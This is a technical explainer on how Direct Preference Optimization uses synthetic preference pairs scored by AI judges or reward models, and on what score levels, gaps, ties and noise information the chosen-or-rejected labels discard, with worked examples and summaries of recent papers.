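# What Information Is Lost When Preference Optimization Is Trained on Synthetic Pairwise Comparisons

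## From scores and verdicts to preference pairs to a trained policy

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. After training the model to predict text and fine-tuning it on example answers, the developer adjusts it using comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on these pairs without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. Many open training recipes now include this method, known as DPO.

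At first people made the comparisons, partly because ranking two answers is often easier than writing a good one. But people are slow and cost money, so many projects use synthetic pairs, which a machine judges. The judge may be a reward model, a network trained to output one number for a response, or an AI judge, a general language model that the developer prompts to rate or compare responses. These judges can provide more information than which response won, such as scores on several aspects, a margin, a probability, or a tie. Standard DPO uses only which response won. How much that matters depends on how the pair was made and how the training loss uses it.

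### Three ways to make a pair

In the most common method, the developer samples several responses to a prompt and has an AI judge give each one a proxy score, which stands in for human judgment. The developer then keeps two responses and records which one scored higher as the label.

A reward model can replace the judge. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sampled several responses from the model in training and paired the ones that a reward model ranked highest and lowest. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for the writing prompts of a small model from the video company Bilibili. An online variant makes the pairs during training. *Voxtral* (2025), on a speech model from the French company Mistral,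 describes sampling two responses from the current model and ranking them with a reward model that takes only a transcript of the audio as input.

In the third method, an AI judge compares the two responses side by side. *FinTrace* (2026), on models that call financial tools, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare a model's own attempt at a task with a reference attempt. The two appear in random order because judges can favour a position, and the judge can choose either one or declare a tie. Only pairs where the reference won were used for training, so the verdict works as a filter and the reference is the preferred response in every remaining pair. *Thomson* (2026), on models for legal and other professional work, gives the judge access to the expert-written document behind each question, so that a correct answer can beat a more fluent one with a subtle error.

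These methods discard different information. A judge that gives only a verdict may never have produced a number, whereas a recipe that starts from ratings discards numbers it already has. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls pairing from ratings "an algorithmic choice". One possible reason to do it is that subtracting one score from another removes anything that depends on the prompt alone, such as a judge's harshness on hard questions. According to the paper, the evidence on whether pairing helps is mixed.

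### UltraFeedback and its binarised release

The best-known example of the ratings method is *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had four models answer each one. The four were drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. The dataset contains 255,864 responses.

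GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given a written standard for each score and had to explain each rating. It saw all four responses to a prompt at once, which was meant to keep its standards from shifting between calls. In a separate step, it read each response alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

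Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the aspect scores and another on the overall scores, each mixed with other open datasets, and tested both on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons outside the training data. The model trained with aspect scores predicted the human choice 65.2% of the time, and the one trained with overall scores 62.0%. They suggest that rating aspect by aspect may be more precise, and that seeing four responses together may make the scores more consistent. So even before any pairing, a proxy score may depend on which other responses the judge saw.

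Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned these ratings into pairs to train a chat model with DPO. Their rule for each prompt is short:

1. Take the response with the highest mean score as chosen.
2. Take one of the other three at random as rejected.

They picked the rejected response at random, rather than using the lowest-scoring one, because this gave more varied data and a harder training task. The paper is slightly ambiguous here, because elsewhere it describes the rejected response as a random *lower-scoring* one, which would rule out a response tied for the top score.

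This procedure reduces sixteen aspect scores per prompt to one label. The four responses to each prompt allow six comparisons, and Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in their full data. The paired version, known as the binarised release, has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). It keeps fewer than a fifth of the available comparisons and omits the aspect scores and two of the four responses to each prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the binarised version as widely used in DPO-style training, and points out that where helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single verdict has to favour one of them.

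### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Open projects still build pairs this way, but they now tend to sample responses from the model they are about to train and to select pairs more strictly. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a family of Japanese and English models whose developers sampled four responses to each prompt from their own fine-tuned model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with ties broken at random. The developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the bottom score. For safety prompts, they used a five-point scale and looser thresholds. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length from being mistaken for quality.

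Scores are thus used only to select pairs. A pair with scores of 7 and 5 and a pair with scores of 10 and 1 both pass the filter and enter training with the same label. Someone who knows the recipe can infer that every chosen helpfulness response scored at least 7, but the DPO loss does not use that information.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) follows nearly the same plan, with four candidates, Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge and a minimum gap. But it ranks the candidates by a composite of the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. It also requires the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, so its labels reflect more than the judge's preference.

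Some current preference pairs are built without a scorer. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The labels in these pairs record which model wrote each response, so no score was discarded in making them. Another 125,000 pairs come from a GPT judge.

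*Ministral 3* (2026), on small models from Mistral, is the main exception to hard labels among these recipes. Its reward model reads two sampled responses together and outputs the probability that each is the better one. The developers calibrated those probabilities and used them in the loss in place of a winner and a loser, so a narrow win trains the model differently from a wide one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

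Suppose a judge rates three responses to one prompt on a ten-point scale, giving A a 9, B an 8 and C a 3. Pairing the highest score with the lowest gives A over C and leaves out B. The random rule from Tunstall and colleagues gives either A over B or A over C, with equal probability. Keeping every comparison gives A over B, B over C and A over C.

To connect scores with comparisons, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It has long served to rank sports players from the results of their matches. Each item has a fixed score s, and the probability that item i beats item j is

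P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An equivalent statement uses log-odds, the logarithm of a win rate divided by one minus that win rate. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a comparison equal the gap between the two scores.

One can picture this as a judge who, at each comparison, sees each score plus random noise and picks the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with a scale of one, the formula above follows exactly. One point of score is then worth one unit of log-odds, and the example works out as follows.

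| Comparison | Gap in score | Odds | Win rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | A chosen, B rejected |
| B against C | 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | B chosen, C rejected |
| A against C | 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% | A chosen, C rejected |

The last column holds three labels of the same kind. The first label does not show that the comparison was close and would have gone the other way about one time in four.

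The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to all three scores leaves every win rate unchanged, so comparisons can determine the scores only up to an additive constant, as Fang and colleagues note. The derivation of DPO assumes that the verdicts of AI judges follow this model, but whether they do is a separate question.

### From pairs to a trained policy

In this literature a policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The policy before preference training is the reference policy, π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that earlier methods pursued with reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy that maximises

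average of r(x, y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, the score the policy is trained to increase. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference policy. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

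This problem has an exact solution. Some algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), where

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never below zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy: the reference policy with each response weighted up or down by its exponentiated reward.

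Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and their rewards are their scores of 9, 8 and 3. With β = 2, the best policy gives A 60%, B 37% and C 3%. With β = 0.5, the value in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the penalty is weaker and the shares become 88%, 12% and almost 0%. The sizes of the gaps between scores affect these shares. If B had scored 4 instead of 8, its share would have been much smaller.

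For a real language model the solution is hard to use as it stands, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could write. The step that makes DPO possible is to run the formula backwards and express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than under the reference policy and negative for those it has made less likely. In the example with β = 2, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 1.19, 0.19 and −4.81. The gaps are still 1, 5 and 6, but all three values have dropped by 7.81, the value of β log Z(x).

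That leftover term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels, and with it the sum that nobody could compute. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. The probability that y_w wins is then

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log(π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Everything in this expression is either β or a probability that a language model can supply. The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π\* and to adjust its parameters θ until the observed labels are as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

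−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This is the DPO loss. (IPO, a close relative, fits the same pairs with a squared loss.) In effect, the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the policy's own implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, so losing the cancelled term does not matter for this objective.

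The loss does not include the original scores. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight the more the current implicit rewards favor the rejected response. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. A over B, with a score gap of 1, therefore gets the same weight as A over C, with a gap of 6. The policy can learn about the size of these gaps only through the labels, for instance if a noisy judge compared A with B many times and B won about a quarter of the comparisons. Sorting stored scores produces no such variation, because a response scored 9 always ranks above one scored 8.

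### What a label can drop

For responses like A, B and C, a chosen-or-rejected label can leave out:

- The level, meaning how good each response is in absolute terms. Scores of 9 and 8 give the same label as scores of 3 and 2. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, observe that one label fits two good responses, two poor ones, or one of each.
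- The gap. B is a slightly worse answer than A and C is a bad one, yet as rejected responses they look alike.
- How certain the verdict was. A judge that would prefer A in 73 comparisons out of 100 leaves the same single record as one that would prefer it in all of them.
- Ties. Had B also scored 9, the rule in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* would have picked the chosen response by a random draw between A and B. The recipe in *FinTrace* discards any pair that the judge calls a tie.
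- The responses never compared. When a recipe pairs the highest score with the lowest, B leaves no trace in the data, although it was nearly as good as A.

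## What is lost about how good each response is

### Shifting every score for a prompt

A preference pair does not record how good its responses are in absolute terms, so scores of 9 and 8 produce the same label as scores of 2 and 1. Repeating the comparison does not recover this information, because the gap is 1 in both cases and the first response therefore wins 73% of the time in each.

In theory this loss does no harm, because shifting the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the best penalised policy. If A, B and C from the earlier example each scored 7 points less, their shares with β = 2 would still be 60%, 37% and 3%. The model has to give some answer, and an equal change to every score doesn't make any answer better relative to the others. Rafailov and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward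 up to such a shift.

This argument holds only if the shift applies to every response the model could write, but a preference dataset usually has only two responses per prompt.

### Two responses against all the others

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 10% each, and the other 80% goes to responses that all score 5. With β = 2, the best policy depends heavily on the level of A and B:

| | A | B | Other responses |
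|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Best policy if A scores 9 and B scores 8 | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Best policy if A scores 2 and B scores 1 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 95.7% |

A and B should both become more likely if they are better than the alternatives, and less likely if they are worse. In either case A ends up about 1.65 times as likely as B, and comparisons between A and B can establish only that ratio. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to compare A or B with another response.

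Viano and colleagues make the same argument about real training data. When both responses are good, it makes sense for the model to imitate both, and when both are poor, to forget both. Pushing the two apart makes sense only when one is good and the other poor. (Their own algorithms add the rating gap to the data, which is 1 in both rows of the example.)

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises a response's probability when its true win rate, in the pairs where it appears, is higher than the win rate the current model implies. At the start of training, the model implies a 50% win rate for every pair. A response that scores 8 but is only compared with a 9 wins 27% of the time, so it loses probability, while a response that scores 2 but is only compared with a 1 gains probability.

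### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, and very different policies can give the same difference. The three trained policies in this table do, with β = 0.5:

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | Other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Both gain | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Both lose | 5% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 0.53 |
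| Both nearly vanish | 1% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 0.53 |

A model in the last row fits the pair as well as one in the second row, although it almost never writes the answer the judge preferred.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found this decline in both training and test data.

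The chosen response can lose probability even though each step pushes it up and the rejected one down, because both pushes go through the same network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that changing the probability of one output necessarily changes that of others. If the network represents the two responses in similar ways, pushing the rejected one down also lowers the chosen one. The two pushes largely cancel where the representations overlap, leaving a push in the direction in which they differ. Other responses that lie in that direction gain probability, whatever their quality.

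Razin and colleagues showed that displacement does not require long responses or conflicting pairs. They trained models on a single prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and called for a one-word answer. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words that gained most.

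Their larger experiment resembles an ordinary synthetic pipeline. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two responses to a set of unsafe prompts, and a judge model marked every response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the label marked one acceptable response as rejected. Although the only aim of the DPO training was to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma.

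This looks like the case of two good responses that Viano and colleagues describe, but how good the responses are is only part of the explanation. Razin and colleagues also trained on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Lowering the probability of both responses should have helped there, yet refusal rates fell again. Razin and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the two responses. To measure it, they sum the network's internal vectors over each response and score how closely the two sums align, relative to the size of the chosen response's sum. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in those with low scores. In the refusal data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

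Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low similarity scores. The judge's marks on individual responses, which the pairs discard, could therefore have been used to identify many of the harmful pairs without any analysis of the network, even though each mark was only a yes or a no.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the loss itself. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises departures from the reference policy over all responses, but they prove that penalising departures only on the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. Under this second objective, moving probability to responses outside the dataset incurs no penalty. If t is the new probability of a response in the dataset divided by its old one, its penalty is proportional to t log t, which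 is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 37%. The best policies for the second objective therefore cut every response in the dataset to about 37% of its reference probability or less, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is almost always true with two responses per prompt.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, for four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the original model, with GPT-4 as judge, fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four. A modified loss whose penalty is lowest at t = 1 kept the win rate near 51% and reduced the decline in the chosen responses' likelihood, but did not stop it. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, and many recipes train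 for fewer passes, so the size of the harm may differ in other settings.

The equivalence between DPO and the penalised objective assumes a model that can represent any distribution over responses, and real networks cannot. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely responses that score 2, 3 and 1. Its toy model has a single parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better, but it also lowers the probability of the second, which is the best response. With β = 5, that probability falls from 33% to about 27%, and the average score falls from 2 to 1.94. This happens even with unlimited data and an exact minimum of the loss, so better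 optimisation would not remove the problem.

A common remedy is to add a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and saw little of the decline, but ran no comparison without the term. In the refusal experiment, a similar term prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. If both responses are poor, the term still trains the model to imitate the better one, so choosing this remedy requires some knowledge of how good the responses are.

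### Training on weak pairs and strong pairs

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is mostly benign in that setting. Two groups have tested more directly whether the absolute quality of the responses matters, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from two weak responses as long as one is better than the other. In a toy test, they trained a model whose answers initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs indicated that more headings were better, but not how many were enough.

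Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks before preference training. Training it on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one raised the average to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built with much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, raised it to 63.0. The results were almost the same even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses clearly lower in the Qwen pairs (3.98 out of 5) than in the original data (4.44).

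But the level did matter at both ends of the range. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the model in training, brought smaller gains. Pairing responses from a 72B model with ones from a 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than it was before training, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell during that training. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that when both responses are much better than what the model can write, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour, but they leave open what else about those pairs might be responsible.

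Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put more weight on the chosen response. When they held the quality gap constant and raised the quality of the chosen responses, results improved. When they fixed the chosen responses and varied the rejected ones, little changed. Their theory gives a reason. Let π_w and π_l be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come, drawn independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then proportional to

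π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the trained model matches π_w, the distribution of the chosen responses. It learns to write like those responses, whether they are excellent or mediocre.

The two results are easier to reconcile if what matters is how good the responses are relative to the model being trained. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helps until they are roughly as good as the model's own, and adds little after that. The text of the responses also matters, because it stays in the data even though the label doesn't record how good they are. A developer who switches to better writers therefore changes what the model is trained on, even if every label stays the same.

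### The case for dropping the level

A judge's absolute scores can also be misleading. Suppose a judge scores responses to hard prompts two points too low, so that responses worth 9 and 7 receive 7 and 5. The gap is still 2, but anyone who trusts the raw scores will think both responses are worse than they are.

Lee and colleagues study when it pays to discard such information. They compare two ways of training a scorer on numerical ratings. Regression on values fits the scorer's output to each rating. Regression on differences takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the difference between their outputs to the difference between their ratings. They assume that the average rating has two parts,

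r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

where f is something the scorer can learn and b is a disturbance that depends only on the prompt. In r(x, y) − r(x, y′) the disturbance cancels. Regression on values has to fit b as well, and if the scorer cannot represent it, the attempt can distort the estimate of f.

When the scorer is chosen from a finite set of candidates, their error bound for regression on values includes a term for this misfit, which more data does not remove. The bound for regression on differences has no such term. They also construct a case in which, as the number of prompts grows, the scorer trained on differences picks the best response with near certainty, while the one trained on values keeps picking much worse responses.

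For linear scorers, which take a weighted sum of features, neither method is always better. Subtraction removes the disturbance, but it also removes information. If nearly all the responses to a prompt share the feature that matters, most differences are close to zero and provide little information about its weight, while the values still provide some. However, a feature that marks a rare kind of prompt can make regression on values unstable, but it cancels out of the differences.

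Lee and colleagues simulated this trade-off using 200 prompts with eight sampled responses each, where only 2% of the responses had the less common value of the decisive feature. They measured regret, the reward lost by following the scorer instead of picking the best response. Without a disturbance, regression on values had lower regret by 0.004. Regression on differences had lower regret by 0.019 when the disturbance was half as large as the typical true signal, and by 0.249 when it was twice as large as the signal. When the less common value never appeared, regression on values had much lower regret at every disturbance size tested.

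In a test with language-model responses, they had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the responses with each of three existing reward models. They trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and tested them on the other 200. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, regression on differences had lower regret than the pairwise method under all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. A smaller test used the scorers to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition maths problems, this time with chosen-or-rejected labels for the pairwise method. Regression on differences solved 16 problems with linear scorers, compared with 15 for the pairwise method, and 13 compared with 10 with small neural networks. These differences are too small to be strong evidence that either method is better.

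These results support dropping the level when the task is to choose among responses to one prompt, because shifting all their scores equally cannot change the choice. The support is weaker for DPO pairs because, except in the maths test, regression on differences kept the size of every gap and had many responses per prompt to compare. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss that DPO uses.

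## How far score gaps can be recovered from win rates

### From win rates back to gaps

Many labels for the same pair can give the size of the score gap, as long as the judge's verdicts sometimes vary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks one over the other. If a judge compares A with B a thousand times and picks A 731 times, the odds are 731 to 269 and the log-odds are 1.00, which is the gap between scores of 9 and 8. If it picks B over C 993 times in a thousand, the log-odds are 4.95, close to the true gap of 5.

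The method depends on the judge being inconsistent. We can infer that A and B are close because B often beats A, and that B and C are far apart because C very rarely beats B. A judge that always gave the same verdict on a given pair would produce win rates of 100% and infinite log-odds, whether the pair was close or far apart.

DPO performs this inversion without anyone computing a win rate. Suppose a pair appears many times in the data and i wins a share p of the comparisons. Write m for the gap between the two implicit rewards. The average loss on the pair is

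−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The loss has slope σ(m) − p, so it is lowest where σ(m) = p, which is where m equals the log-odds of p. With a win rate of 73.1%, training stops pushing A and B apart once their implicit rewards differ by 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends this to a whole dataset by showing that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the divergence between the true win rates and the model's. So if some set of scores fits all the win rates, and the model can represent those scores, minimising the loss recovers the win rate of every pair compared in the data.

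Synthetic datasets rarely contain the same pair twice, but a network can pool pairs that it represents similarly. If a thousand prompts each have a clear answer and a slightly wordier one, and the clear answer wins 731 times, a model that treats these pairs alike will learn a score gap of about 1.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues showed this kind of pooling in a small simulation (*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, 2023). They gave a simulated annotator a two-peaked distribution of preferences over the numbers from −10 to 10. They drew 32,768 random pairs of numbers and one verdict for each pair, with the odds of preferring one number to the other equal to the ratio of their densities. A small neural network trained on the verdicts reproduced the two-peaked distribution, although it essentially never saw the same pair twice.

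### Gaps relative to the judge's noise

The calculation so far assumes the judge's noise has a scale of one. If the scale is τ instead, the win rate becomes σ((s_i − s_j) / τ) and the log-odds equal the gap divided by τ. A judge with τ = 2 would prefer A to B 62% of the time, B to C 92% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. A judge with τ = 1 that scored the responses 4.5, 4 and 1.5 would have the same win rates, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two judges.

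For DPO this matters less than it might seem. At the minimum of the loss, the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B equals the log-odds:

β log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)) = (s_A − s_B) / τ

Dividing by β and applying the same equation to every pair gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( s(x, y) / (βτ) )

This is the best policy for the true scores, but with a penalty coefficient of βτ instead of β. With β = 2 and τ = 2, the model learns the policy that is best for β = 4. A developer who picks β by trying several values can correct for this without knowing τ.

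In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) removes the noise level from the problem by targeting the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed distance of the reference policy. The developer sets that distance instead of β, and doubling every score doesn't change the target policy.

The correction fails when the noise level varies between prompts. Replacing τ with τ(x) in the derivation gives an effective coefficient of βτ(x), which also varies, even though the developer set only one β. The table shows three prompts, each with three responses scored 9, 8 and 3 that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 2.

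| Prompt | Noise τ(x) | Effective β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary request | 1 | 2 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Matter of taste | 2 | 4 | 50% | 39% | 11% |

Changing β multiplies all three effective values by the same factor, so it can't make them equal. The result from Kallus doesn't help either, because it assumes one noise distribution for the whole dataset.

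Whether this is a problem depends on where the noise comes from. If verdicts vary because reasonable judges differ in taste, it seems sensible for the model to change less on those prompts. If they vary because the judge makes more mistakes on long prompts, the model learns too little from quality differences that are as large as those on short prompts.

*MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) builds prompt-level variation into the loss. It gives the example that judges would agree more on "1 + 1 = ?" than on the best American city to live in. Each prompt gets a dispersion φ(x) between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean judges hardly agree, and the gap in implicit rewards inside the DPO loss is multiplied by −2 log φ(x). The loss is ordinary DPO when this factor equals 1. If the factor equals 1/τ(x), the noise cancels and the fitted gap is again the gap in scores.

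That requires an estimate of the dispersion. Chen and colleagues estimate it from how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, which needs no additional labels. They report that using the method as an add-on raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by nearly 2%. However, the estimate measures how uncertain the model is about what to write, while τ(x) measures how much the judge's verdicts vary. The correction is only as good as the match between the two, and an AI judge might be quite consistent about a question with many possible answers.

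Noise can also differ between responses to the same prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a distribution over ratings instead of one number. The win rate is then the probability that a rating drawn for one response exceeds a rating drawn for the other. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where all the distributions are Gumbel with the same scale.

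When the score distributions differ in shape, a win rate reflects the judge's uncertainty as well as the difference in quality. Suppose the judge's scores for A and B are independent and normally distributed, with means of 9 and 8. If both have a standard deviation of 1, A wins 76% of the time. If B's standard deviation is 3, A wins only 62% of the time, although neither mean has changed.

### The assumed shape of the noise

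Turning a win rate into a score gap also requires an assumption about the shape of the noise. The main alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is the Thurstone model, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. The next table shows the gaps that both models give for the win rates in the running example. The Thurstone gaps are rescaled so that the gap between A and B is 1, since only relative sizes can be recovered.

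| Comparison | Win rate | Gap under logistic noise | Gap under normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 99.3% | 5 | 4.0 |
| A against C | 99.75% | 6 | 4.6 |

For the same win rates, the logistic model puts C five times as far below B as B is below A, and the normal model puts it about four times as far. The normal curve has thinner tails, so a smaller gap is enough to make upsets this rare. If the judge's noise were normal, DPO would exaggerate the larger gap. The effect on the policy is small here. With β = 2, C would get a share of 3% instead of the correct 5%.

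A third response also makes it possible to check the assumed noise distribution, which can't be done with only two responses per prompt. The gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two gaps. Under logistic noise it does, since 1 + 5 = 6. Under normal noise the other two gaps add up to 5.0, but comparing A and C directly gives 4.6, so the normal model can't be right for this judge.

Kallus formalizes this idea, proving that if the responses are varied enough and all three comparisons within a group of three responses can occur, the win rates determine the best policy within a given distance of the reference policy, whatever the shape of the noise. A curve that stretched some gaps more than others would break the addition rule, so the scores are determined up to one scale factor for all of them and a separate shift for each prompt.

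Checking the shape takes a lot of data. Given the first two win rates above, a judge with normal noise would prefer A to C 99.90% of the time, compared with 99.75% for the logistic judge. In 10,000 comparisons, C would win 10 times on average with the normal judge and 25 times with the logistic one.

The shape matters more when it is far from logistic. In a simulation, Kallus trained small neural-network policies on 1,000 pairs, with ten possible responses to each prompt. The win rate was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right by the same amount, so the noise was logistic when the shift was zero. When the shift was large, responses of similar quality won about equally often, and the win rate rose steeply only once the quality gap was about as large as the shift.

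At a fixed distance from the reference policy, the average reward of the DPO policies fell as the shift grew. A method that estimated the shape of the noise along with the policy did best at every shift, including zero. Another method that left the shape open held roughly steady but performed less well, which Kallus attributes to a loss that is hard to optimise. Dropping the logistic assumption can therefore help, but the result depends on how the method estimates the curve.

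Dumoulin and colleagues raise a more general problem. Even when the win rates are known exactly, the correct interpretation of the trained policy depends on how the annotator is assumed to have produced them. They consider an annotator with an ideal distribution of responses, p\*, that might choose between responses in two ways. Under the Luce choice rule, the odds of A over B are p\*(A) / p\*(B). The annotator might instead compare how much each response improves on the reference policy, using the formula in the DPO loss.

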